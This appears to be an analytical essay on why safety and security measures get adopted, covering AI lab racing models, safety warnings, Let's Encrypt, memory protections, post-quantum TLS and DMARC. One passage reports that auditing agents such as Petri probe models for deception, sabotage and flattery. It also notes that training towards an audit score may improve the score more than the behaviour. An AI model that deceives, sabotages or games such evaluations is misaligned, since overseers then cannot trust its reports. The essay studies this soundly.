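The prize matters a lot to each lab but little to the group, because some lab will win it anyway. The two-lab game can include the same effect. Suppose half of the technique's cost of 2 is profit lost to a faster rival. A lab still loses 0.5 by adopting, whatever the rival does. But if both adopt, neither is slower and neither loses that profit, so each earns 12 instead of 11. Competition on speed can make a technique look more expensive to each lab than it would be if all of them adopted it.

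The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common limit. If each lab is first made to count the full danger of its own research, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. The contest and the undercounting of danger reinforce each other, since a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed.

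One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three labs would. If one lab slows to the jointly optimal level, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

Competition also reduces the benefit of better safety methods. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But racing labs speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66 per cent.

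Gan's figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the assumed pace, which means the model can't be used to estimate how strong the contest really is. It also holds the labs' safety effort fixed, so it covers how fast they go but not which techniques they adopt.

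### When a warning helps a rival

Armstrong and colleagues' result about information has a practical counterpart in public safety warnings. A lab that warns the public about a dangerous capability also gives its rivals a hint about its progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders fix them. Ding (2026) uses this case to introduce a model of such warnings in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, but notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

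In the model, a lab has proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. A warning leads defenders to take precautions, which makes an accident less likely. The warning proves only that the danger exists, but because advanced projects are more likely to find such dangers, a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. A rival's speeding up hurts advanced labs most because their lead is the most valuable, so they stay silent more often. In one of Ding's examples, 18 per cent of advanced labs with proof of a danger publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

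The rival knows this, so it doesn't always speed up after a warning. If it did, so few advanced labs would publish warnings that a warning would no longer be a good sign of progress. In the same example, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

Rewarding labs for warnings can therefore backfire. Ding's numerical example gives these results, with the reward in the model's own units:

| Outside reward for reporting | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
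|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk if there is no reward for publishing them. The lab's only reason to publish is then to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, so it publishes only if the resulting precautions reduce the risk more than a faster rival raises it. A large enough reward gives the lab another reason to publish, so it may do so even when the warning raises the risk overall. The confidential channel helps because advanced labs can use it to warn defenders without alerting the rival.

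The reassuring result for unrewarded warnings depends on the lab sharing the harm. Ding points out that the result can fail if a warning protects the lab's own users while the faster race endangers other people.

### When competition favours safety

Competition can also push firms to spend more on safety if unsafe products cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or damage to its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by collecting more data for safety training.

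An agency that makes fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from the others. The agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The size of the effect depends on the number of firms $m$ and on how similar their products are, $\gamma$, which runs from 0 to 1. Tsoy's equations imply that a small cut in costs is worth

$$\frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

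times as much to a firm that makes it alone as to each firm when all of them make it. For five firms with $\gamma = 0.5$, this is 2.3. It is the same kind of rivalry as in Gan's model, but here a firm gets ahead by being safer.

However, more competition can reduce total investment in safety, because additional competitors lower each firm's profits and with them the return on safety spending. AI labs are also in the provider's position, not the agencies'. The provider's safety work benefits every customer, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through access fees, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's main model has no rival providers, leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes that extra safety investment never makes the product less useful.

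In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that competitive pressure to release new models has also given labs strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Rinehart's main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said of such auditing agents that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that developers can improve step by step.

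Misalignment scores in these audits fell substantially over 2025, while models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, although Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

These scores are good evidence that alignment can improve during a race, but weaker evidence that the race caused the improvement. If competition were the main cause, one would expect xAI, which competes in the same market, to have improved too. The labs that did improve may have had other reasons, such as their staff's convictions or the arrival of a cheap test. Training towards a score may also improve the score more than the behaviour it is meant to measure.

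Still, Rinehart is probably right about some kinds of safety. A business that lets a model work on its files has a reason to avoid models that deceive it or sabotage its work. Competition also rewards alignment methods that make a model more useful, as RLHF did.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why this may not extend to other kinds. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. The report's example is a system that people use to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim is not the customer, who may even prefer a model that allows this. Buyers have reason to reward safety that protects them, if they can see it, but much less reason to pay to protect strangers.

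Even buyers who care about safety may not be able to compare it across products. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose their internal test results or the safety problems they find. Public benchmarks don't make up for this. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

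The chance of exposure may have to be quite high before it changes a developer's choice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market in which customers may discover that a developer has ignored safety and abandon its product, leaving it with no earnings. With the per-round payoffs from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a developer facing a safe rival earns 2.4 by being unsafe and 1 by being safe. Ignoring the final prize, safety pays better only if the chance of exposure is above 58 per cent.

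Harm to third parties also weakens the other solutions to the two-lab game. Suppose the technique prevents as much harm as before, but most of it would have fallen on outsiders, so each adoption saves each lab only 0.5 instead of 1.5. Cutting the cost from 2 to 1 is no longer enough, because an adopter still loses 0.5. A shift of 1 in profit from customers leaves the same loss. Even an agreement that both labs can check fails, because they would earn 9 each by adopting together and 10 each by doing nothing. Without help from customers, a lab will adopt such a technique out of self-interest only if it costs less than 0.5 or improves the product enough to make up the difference.

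## Lowering the cost: free and automatic web certificates

Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994, but in 2015 browsers still loaded 55 to 70 per cent of pages without encryption (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019). The obstacle was the cost to each site of switching it on. Every major browser and web server program had supported HTTPS for years, so a site that adopted it protected its visitors at once, whatever other sites did.

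Very little of that cost was computing power. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) explains that better software, faster processors and encryption functions built into the chips had resolved the long-standing concern that encryption was slow. Hosting companies often keep many websites at one internet address, and Internet Explorer on Windows XP could not request the certificate of a particular site there. This obstacle was also disappearing. Microsoft stopped supporting XP in 2014, and by late 2016 its share of use had fallen to about 0.5 per cent.

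### What a certificate still cost

In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a one-year, single-site certificate. Prices ranged from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated basic certificates from all sellers the same.

The site's operator then had to generate a secret key, write a formal request, prove control of the domain and wait, sometimes for days. Installing the certificate took obscure commands, which many people copied from a tutorial without understanding them. In usability studies, administrators often needed more than an hour for the installation alone. Aas and colleagues also cite a finding from 2013 that operators had set up only 45 per cent of certificates correctly, and about 13 per cent so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

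Operators had to renew their certificates every year or so. About 20 per cent lapsed before anyone renewed them, and browsers then showed visitors a warning.

At the average price and an hour of work per site, a hosting company would have spent $1.78 million and 10,000 hours a year encrypting 10,000 customers' sites.

### How ACME replaces the work

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates. It opened to the public in December 2015, charges nothing and needs no human at either end. Its computers deal with software on the web server, called a client, through a protocol named ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment):

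1. The client creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt. It signs its later requests with the secret one.
2. The client sends an order that lists the domain names the certificate should cover.
3. For each name, Let's Encrypt sends back a random code and a choice of tests.
4. In the most common test, the client puts the code in a file at a set address on the website. It can also put the code in the domain's entry in the directory of names.
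5. Let's Encrypt looks for the code over the internet. Finding it there shows that the client controls the domain.
6. The client sends the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.
7. The client installs the certificate. Certbot, a popular client, edits the web server's settings itself and undoes the changes if a check fails.
8. Before the certificate expires, the client orders a new one in the same way.

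The test shows that an applicant controls a domain, but not who the applicant is. Other authorities sold more expensive certificates for which their staff checked a company's registration documents. Let's Encrypt didn't offer these because software couldn't do the checks, and research had found that visitors didn't notice the difference.

Automation also brought new risks. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that on many shared servers an attacker could pass one of the tests for somebody else's site. Let's Encrypt disabled that test immediately, allowed it again only for a few hosts that were not vulnerable, and later replaced it.

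Browsers accepted the certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for them. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a 2012 scheme for proving a site's identity through DNSSEC. DANE required changes to both browsers and servers, so it faced the bootstrapping problem and almost nobody adopted it.

### Why the certificates last 90 days

Other authorities traditionally sold certificates that lasted a year or more. In *Why ninety-day lifetimes for certificates?*, Aas (2015) gives two reasons for choosing 90 days: a stolen key is useful for less time, and a short lifetime encourages automation.

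It does this by making manual renewal more time-consuming. Someone who spends an hour on each certificate needs at least four hours a year instead of one, whereas someone with a working client spends no extra time. Let's Encrypt could have pushed harder for automation with an even shorter lifetime, but the tools were new in 2015, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that automation mattered less than letting everyone enable HTTPS, by hand if necessary.

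The short lifetime also pressed client programmers to automate renewal. In *Pros and cons of 90-day certificate lifetimes*, an early discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, a member of the project predicted that hosting companies would eventually request most of the certificates, and argued that short lifetimes would make programmers take automation seriously. Four months into the service, most clients seemed to be adding automatic renewal. A later post points out that with longer lifetimes, their programmers could have put it off until late 2016.

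By 2019, only 2.9 per cent of Let's Encrypt renewals came after the old certificate had expired. This figure leaves out sites that never renewed, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier lapse rate of 20 per cent. Aertsen included those sites and found that at least 70 per cent of the names were still covered a year after their first certificate. Most of the losses came around the first and second renewals, when an operator finds out whether the automation works.

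Other certificate authorities resisted shorter lifetimes. In February 2017 they voted on a proposal from a Google engineer to cut the maximum from 39 months to 398 days. According to Helme's *Why we need to do more to reduce certificate lifetimes*, 24 voted against it and only Let's Encrypt voted in favour. Since then the industry has agreed on a limit of 47 days from March 2029, which would be very hard to meet by renewing certificates by hand. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its default lifetime to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days a year later.

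### How hosting companies built it in

A hosting company can set up the automation once and then switch on HTTPS for every site it manages, without its customers having to do anything. By 2019 around 200 hosting providers had built Let's Encrypt into their services, including Squarespace, WordPress and OVH.

Let's Encrypt's records for December 2018 and January 2019 show the effect. Certbot, which mostly serves people who run their own servers, accounted for half of the internet addresses that requested certificates but only 11 per cent of the domain names covered. cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies often offer their customers, accounted for 3 per cent of the addresses but 49 per cent of the names.

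Hosting companies also had reasons not to offer HTTPS to every customer. Aertsen notes that they could reserve it for their more profitable packages, and that some resold paid certificates. But offering it to everyone could set a company apart from its competitors, and customers might one day expect it as standard.

### Growth and budget

Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and its billionth in 2020. According to figures quoted by Cyber Security News, it served about 46 million websites in June 2017 on $2.61 million a year, and nearly 192 million in 2020 on about $3.35 million. The cost per site therefore fell from 5.7 cents a year to 1.7.

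The cost per certificate is lower because each site needs several a year. The 2019 budget was about $3.3 million, and 91 million certificates were valid that January. Replacing each one every 90 days takes about 370 million certificates a year, which works out to just under one cent each. Staff account for about two-thirds of the spending, and since the daily work is automated, issuing more certificates adds little to the total. The budget leaves out donated hosting and services, so the full cost is somewhat higher.

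In November 2024 Let's Encrypt reached 500 million active domains, or 59 per cent of all websites, according to ISRG (2024), the non-profit that runs it. ISRG (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt grew from 492 million websites to 762 million in one year.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much encryption has spread recently. Let's Encrypt (2025) reports that below 30 per cent of page loads worldwide used HTTPS when the service started, and around 80 per cent did some five years later. The share has stayed there since, although the number of certificates has kept rising. Browser makers also began to mark unencrypted pages as insecure during the years of fast growth, so cheaper certificates were not the only possible cause.

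### Was price or labour the greater barrier?

Free certificates existed before Let's Encrypt. From 2011, an authority called StartCom gave them to non-commercial sites but charged to cancel them. Some other authorities automated part of the process but still charged for certificates. Neither approach brought HTTPS to most of the web.

Aertsen studied who used Let's Encrypt in its first year. Hosting companies accounted for 68 per cent of the domains with certificates, and three of these companies, Automattic (the owner of WordPress.com), OVH and Shopify, accounted for 47 per cent. Over 90 per cent of the use within hosting was in shared hosting, a cheap service that puts many customers' sites at one IP address. These customers were the least likely to install a certificate themselves.

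Rich organisations also used Let's Encrypt. By September 2016, 19 per cent of the thousand most popular domains had at least one of its certificates, though not always for the main website. Price can hardly have been these organisations' main concern. Aertsen considers automation a stronger reason than price to expect further growth.

In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), Mirian, Thompson and colleagues examined a million popular sites in August 2017 and found that HTTPS worked on 60 per cent of the top 10,000 but only 45 per cent of the rest. A few months later, they signed up with the main hosting companies as ordinary customers to see what it took to get HTTPS.

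| Host | Less popular sites with HTTPS | How a customer got HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 81% | Free and automatic |
| Amazon | 60% | Free on most services, but not automatic |
| Google | 59% | Free, and automatic on some services |
| Digital Ocean | 51% | Customer obtains and installs a certificate |
| OVH | 49% | Free and automatic for new sites |
| Hetzner | 43% | Free on request |
| GoDaddy | 24% | Extra fee or a dearer package |

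Price mattered. GoDaddy, which charged for HTTPS, came last. Among sites with a certificate, the less popular ones were four times as likely as the top 10,000 to have one from Let's Encrypt. When the less popular sites changed certificate authority, 29 per cent of their moves were to Let's Encrypt, against 8 per cent for the top sites. Mirian and colleagues take this as a sign of sensitivity to cost, since these operators already knew how to get a certificate elsewhere. But moving to Let's Encrypt also saved them the yearly renewal, so they may have moved to save money, labour or both.

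The work of setting up HTTPS mattered even when the certificate was free. Cloudflare and Hetzner both offered free HTTPS, but Cloudflare switched it on automatically, and almost twice the share of its sites had it. Certbot made setup easier, but Mirian and colleagues found that knowing whether it supported a site's server software was practically no help in predicting whether the site had HTTPS. Owners still had to hear about Certbot and decide to run it.

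The comparison between hosts is limited because their customers differ. OVH's automatic service did no better than Digital Ocean's manual one, perhaps because Digital Ocean attracts people who can run a server, or because many OVH sites were older than the automatic service.

Labour was probably a greater barrier than price for small sites, if it includes the effort of finding out about HTTPS and deciding to use it. But removing only one of these barriers would often have achieved nothing. Suppose HTTPS is worth $30 a year to the owner of a hobby site, who values an hour of free time at $50. The owner won't buy a $178 certificate, even if it installs itself, or spend an hour installing a free one. The owner will use a certificate only if it is both free and automatic.

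Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate authority can afford to give away millions of certificates only if no human handles them. Free certificates also make automation practical, because a renewal can't fail over an expired credit card and a hosting company can provide certificates to all its customers without paying for each one.

### When protection slows a program down

Automation can remove the work of setting up a security technique, but some techniques also require extra resources with every use, like the extra computing power in Leike's first kind of alignment tax.

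Protections against memory errors are the best-known example. A program written in C or C++ can accidentally write data outside its allotted space, and attackers use such errors to take control of the program. Engineers can add checks that catch the errors, but the checks slow the program down. In *Memory Safe C/C++*, Regehr asks why so few programs use these checks and recommends *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey of the available protections. The survey concludes that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10 per cent tend not to gain wide adoption, and adds that some people put the limit at 5 per cent.

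Its own comparison points to an even lower limit. These are some of the protections it covers:

| Protection | Average slowdown | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the execution of data as code | 0% | Yes |
| Loading shared code at random addresses | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies: a secret value that reveals overwriting | 0% | Yes |
| Shadow stack: a second copy of return addresses | 5% | No |
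| Loading the main program at a random address too (32-bit) | 10% | No |
| Control-flow integrity: restricting where a program can jump | 16% | No |
| Full memory safety | 116% | No |

Every protection in use had an average overhead close to zero, while a shadow stack, with an overhead of 5 per cent, was not in use. An overhead below 10 per cent therefore did not guarantee adoption. The survey has no examples between 0 and 5 per cent, so it can't show exactly where the limit lies. Its figures are also rough, because most come from the tools' own developers, who used different machines and test programs.

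Compatibility was an obstacle as well as speed. Many of the unused protections failed when a protected program called an unprotected library, so a developer couldn't introduce them one piece at a time. According to the survey, this kind of incompatibility is why control-flow integrity and one other technique weren't adopted, even though their overheads were fairly low.

Regehr suggests another explanation. The slowdown may do less harm than the attacks the protection would prevent, but people notice the slowdown immediately and the attacks come later. If so, measuring the protection's benefits more accurately might not persuade anyone, while making it faster would.

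Some of the protections have since become practical. The survey dismissed new hardware features as unrealistic, but Intel began building support for shadow stacks into its processors in 2020. Loading the main program at a random address slows it down much less on 64-bit processors, and major Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu now do it by default.

Other projects avoid the checks by replacing the old code with Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors before the program runs. ISRG has paid for much of the work on Rustls, a Rust library for encrypted connections. It reports that Rustls sets up connections faster and carries more data than OpenSSL, the established library it is meant to replace. Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, included a Rust version of sudo, the program that gives users temporary administrator rights. The main drawback of this approach is the work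 of rewriting the software, which developers do once, rather than a slowdown for every user.

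## Defaults and penalties set by large platforms

A large supplier, such as a hosting company, can change a security setting for millions of customers at once. A gatekeeper, such as a browser maker, can penalise people who aren't its customers. Post-quantum encryption has spread mostly because suppliers changed a default, while penalties helped spread HTTPS and DMARC.

### Who switched on post-quantum encryption

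Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues measured how often servers select post-quantum key exchange in TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, in *Mind the Gap* (2026). Their test program contacted a million leading domains from 11 locations worldwide in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. It offered each server both post-quantum and older methods and recorded which one the server selected.

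About 684,000 domains completed a connection from every location in every round. In July 2025, 31 per cent of them chose a post-quantum method. The share rose to 47 per cent in November and 49 per cent in March, so nearly all the growth came in the first four months. No site that had switched went back. By March, only two sites supported a post-quantum method without preferring it.

Most of the owners probably did nothing. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used clues such as a site's internet address and certificate to estimate who controls its encryption:

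| Who controls the encryption | Share of all sites | Share of post-quantum sites | Sites in this group that default to post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 61% | 94% | Over 75% |
| Owner | 30% | 5% | Under 10% |
| Unclear | 9% | 1.5% | About 8% |

If providers switched on all their remaining sites and nobody else did anything, the total would rise to about 64 per cent. Any further increase depends on owners, who have hardly started.

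Cloudflare and Fastly account for nearly 70 per cent of the post-quantum sites. Both run content delivery networks, which keep copies of customers' pages close to visitors and handle the encrypted connection for the customer.

A British survey shows the supplier's influence even more clearly because it tested two services at each organisation. In *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors*, Loizou and Ghadafi (2026) tested the websites and incoming mail servers of 4,665 organisations on 30 June 2026. Post-quantum key exchange worked on 44.0 per cent of the reachable websites but only 6.4 per cent of the reachable mail servers. Among organisations where both were reachable, 1,419 supported it only on the website and 84 only for mail.

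The gap between web and mail seems better explained by differences between suppliers, since an organisation that worried about quantum computers would presumably protect both. All 242 organisations that used Google's mail servers had post-quantum key exchange, and none of the 1,714 that used Microsoft's did. Government bodies had the highest share of post-quantum websites of any sector, at 56 per cent, but only two had post-quantum key exchange for both web and mail.

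Loizou and Ghadafi also tested how well they could predict which websites had it. A model using only the hosting provider ranked a random adopter above a random non-adopter 96 per cent of the time. A model using only the organisation's sector did so 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A provider's expertise did not guarantee adoption. In the British sample, 95 per cent of sites at Cloudflare had post-quantum key exchange, compared with 38 per cent at Amazon, 7 per cent at Google and under 2 per cent at Microsoft. Google's share was low even though it had been testing post-quantum methods in its browser since 2016. Many customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines and run the encryption themselves, which probably explains some of the difference.

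### Why providers could change the default

A fault in a default setting affects every customer at once, so a provider needs to be confident that a change won't break anything. The design of the new key exchange helped give providers that confidence. Every server that chose a post-quantum method chose X25519MLKEM768, which combines an established method with a new one. An attacker has to break both, so customers are no less secure than before if the new one turns out to be weak. Browsers and servers can also add it independently, because they fall back to the old method if only one side supports it.

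The new method adds almost no overhead. Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared it with the old one on 328,290 domains and found a median added delay of zero. For half the domains, the new method was between 5 milliseconds faster and 5 milliseconds slower, which is ordinary network noise. Each side sends about 1,100 extra bytes. The test machines had good connections, so the delay might be greater for a phone on a slow network, and Google had earlier measured a 4 per cent increase in connection time in desktop Chrome. Still, the overhead is close to that of the memory protections that programmers adopted, which had an average slowdown of about zero.

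According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), a 2018 trial of post-quantum key exchange by Cloudflare and Google broke a small but significant share of connections. Some network equipment was designed on the assumption that a browser's opening message would always fit in a single packet, and the new keys made the message too long. Google contacted the manufacturers one by one. Cloudflare thinks that without these faults, Chrome would probably have expanded its use of post-quantum key exchange five years earlier.

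Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key agreement for almost all its customers in October 2022. Chrome enabled it by default for desktop users in March 2024, so for 17 months Cloudflare offered a protection that hardly any visitor's browser could use. In Ozment and Schechter's model, no one adopts that early. But the burden on Cloudflare was small, and its joint trials with Google gave it good reason to expect that Google would follow. Farrell and Saloner's model, in which firms act on what they expect others to do, fits this case better.

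Use of post-quantum key exchange rose quickly once browsers also had it on by default. It protected 1.8 per cent of human visits to Cloudflare's network in early 2024 and more than half in October 2025. The figure is now 73 per cent, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out that an earlier version of TLS needed nearly five years to reach 15 per cent of sites, while post-quantum key exchange reached 47 per cent within 15 months of the final standard. The comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the newer technique spread, because companies had been experimenting with it for eight years before the standard appeared.

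### Where a supplier's default stops

When someone visits a site that uses Cloudflare, one connection runs from the visitor to Cloudflare, and often another runs from Cloudflare to the customer's own server. Cloudflare controls only one end of each. Browser makers have added post-quantum key exchange on the visitor's side, but upgrading the server is up to the customer. Only 0.5 per cent of these servers supported post-quantum key exchange in 2023, and 3.7 per cent did in October 2025.

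In *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) scanned servers directly and found similarly low figures. Support was 9.1 per cent among web servers and below 1 per cent for each of three mail protocols. Across all seven protocols they tested, 43 per cent of the servers that answered could not use TLS 1.3, which post-quantum key exchange requires.

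People who manage their own sites can get a new default through a software update. OpenSSL, the library behind much of the web's encryption, switched on post-quantum key exchange by default in April 2025. Almost a year later, fewer than 10 per cent of owner-managed sites used it. A software package's new default takes effect only when somebody installs the new version, whereas a provider can change a default for all its customers at once.

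Cloudflare has tried to take over some of the owner's work. Its scans had shown that the fastest way of offering post-quantum connections would break 0.05 per cent of connections to customers' servers. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) explains that the company now tests what each server supports and uses a post-quantum connection wherever it can. The tests cannot add post-quantum support to a server that lacks it.

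Customers also inherit their provider's trade-offs between security and compatibility. Among provider-managed sites, 74 per cent of those with post-quantum key exchange still accepted at least one outdated encryption method, compared with 50 per cent of the other sites at the same providers. Among owner-managed sites the pattern was reversed, at 47 per cent of those with post-quantum key exchange and 53 per cent of those without. An owner who deliberately switches on a new protection may well clean up old settings at the same time, whereas a provider with millions of customers has more reason to keep old browsers working.

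### Government deadlines

Several governments have published dates by which organisations should move to post-quantum cryptography. Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared the most popular sites in countries with different dates and found no clear effect on adoption. An average of 32 per cent of sites used post-quantum key exchange in countries with a target of 2030 or 2031, compared with 46 per cent in countries with later targets.

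Early deadlines probably didn't slow anyone down. Most of the gap disappears in a comparison of sites with the same kind of hosting:

| Sites compared | Target of 2030–2031 | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| All popular national sites | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Sites on Cloudflare | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| Owner-managed sites | 9.6% | 8.4% |

The result is weak evidence about how deadlines will eventually affect adoption. Only eight policies were compared, most of them advisory, and an organisation with a 2030 deadline could reasonably have done nothing by March 2026. The result does show that the early growth had causes other than deadlines.

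### Why signatures are still at zero

Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no site that would use a post-quantum signature in any of their three survey rounds, and Loizou and Ghadafi found no such signatures in the certificates they examined in June 2026. Almost half the web could agree on a key that should withstand a quantum computer, but no site in these surveys could prove its identity with the same protection.

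Part of the reason is that signatures had seemed less urgent, since a forger would need a working quantum computer. But signatures are also much harder to switch on, for reasons Cloudflare sets out:

- All the standard post-quantum signatures have much larger keys and signatures than the ones they replace.
- Certificate authorities need new hardware to issue them, and auditors have to examine that hardware.
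- The forum in which authorities and browser makers agree on rules has to approve the new methods.
- A site needs a post-quantum certificate for new browsers and a traditional one for old browsers, and not all web servers let the operator install both.

Cloudflare could upgrade key exchange by changing its own servers, but upgrading signatures depends on certificate authorities issuing certificates that use the new signatures and browsers accepting them.

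The large platforms are now trying to reduce the number of separate parties involved. Browser makers and Cloudflare are developing Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority signs certificates in batches so that each site sends less data. Cloudflare is also setting up its own certificate authority, described in its *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), and aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027. Cloudflare would then control both the server and the certificate for many sites, so only the browser makers would have to cooperate.

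### A new threat changes the timetable

In April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it would be fully post-quantum, including signatures, by 2029. It made the decision because of two new estimates of the quantum computer an attacker would need. *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026) adds that Google had announced the same date two weeks earlier. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) brought the date forward to 2027 because of research accelerated by AI.

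Two days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with its competitor OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each lab had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both labs had planned to move their systems to those standards "several years out", but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

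The standards had been available since August 2024, and nothing suggests that adopting them suddenly took less money or effort. Instead, the expected benefit rose ($b_i$ in Ozment and Schechter's notation). The labs could presumably have switched earlier, but like most other organisations, they put it off until they saw a more immediate threat.

The finding may also remove one reason for delaying signatures, because a forger who can exploit a weakness in the mathematics doesn't have to wait for a quantum computer. But the labs have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses would make forgery practical.

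Government pressure complicates the case. The labs consulted the US government before they published. On 2 December, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). According to Cloudflare, a 2026 executive order directs federal contractors to meet the post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. This order can't fully explain the labs' new date, which is more than three years earlier. The labs' date is also only a plan for now.

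### How Chrome raised the cost of going without HTTPS

Google runs the most widely used browser and search engine, so it can impose a cost on almost any website. It raised that cost in steps over 12 years:

| Date | What Google did | What a site without HTTPS risked |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Gave HTTPS pages a small advantage in search results | A slightly lower ranking |
| January 2017 | Labelled unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers | Lost sales and sign-ups |
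| July 2018 | Extended the label to all unencrypted pages | Some visitors' trust |
| 2026, before October | Asked permission before opening an unencrypted public site, for users who had chosen stronger protection | Visitors who turn back |
| October 2026 | Did the same for all users by default | Many more such visitors |

Each step became practical partly because earlier adoption had made unencrypted pages rarer. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that while much of the web was still unencrypted, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without constantly interrupting people. But many users didn't notice the labels, which appeared only after the browser had already made the unsafe connection.

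*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced the latest step a year in advance, and Google delivered it on schedule. Chrome now tries every public site over HTTPS first. If that fails, it shows a dismissible warning before connecting without encryption. It doesn't keep warning people about an insecure site they visit regularly.

Google had reason to limit the warnings, since people learn to ignore warnings they see too often. In a trial, the typical user saw fewer than one a week, and 95 per cent of users saw fewer than three. Google also exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. The same private address can belong to different devices on different networks, so no authority can confirm who owns it and issue an ordinary certificate. Warnings there would have penalised people for not doing something that was still complicated.

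Before the change, Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Many had never given switching any attention, though they didn't find it especially hard. Some used unencrypted addresses only to forward visitors to an encrypted page, and nobody had noticed because the browser had no time to show a label. A warning in their customers' browsers gave these companies a reason to look at a problem they could already have fixed.

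Google can act much faster when it considers a threat urgent. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authority keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Sites have 102 days to prepare, compared with a year for the HTTPS change. If nobody replaces the certificate, the site will lose visitors even though the certificate authority chose the key.

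### DMARC and the rules for bulk senders

Mail providers can penalise senders in a similar way. In October 2023 Gmail and Yahoo announced rules for bulk senders, which took effect from February 2024. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users must authenticate the mail and publish a DMARC record, among other things. Mail that breaks the rules may be sent to the spam folder or rejected.

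Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65 per cent, with 265 billion fewer sent in 2024. Companies that send newsletters and receipts had a reason to comply, because their business depends on reaching inboxes.

These figures count messages, however, so they mostly reflect the largest senders. They also cover authentication in general, and a message can be authenticated without any DMARC policy. In Berezin's survey of domains, by contrast, fewer than half of the most popular domains had a DMARC record more than two years after the rules took effect, and many of those records set weak policies.

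Gmail and Yahoo's rules help explain this result, because they accept a record that requests no action. A sender can comply by publishing one line of text, then never return to it. The bare starter records that Berezin found are of this kind. The US order of 2017, by contrast, required federal agencies to have failing mail rejected within a year.

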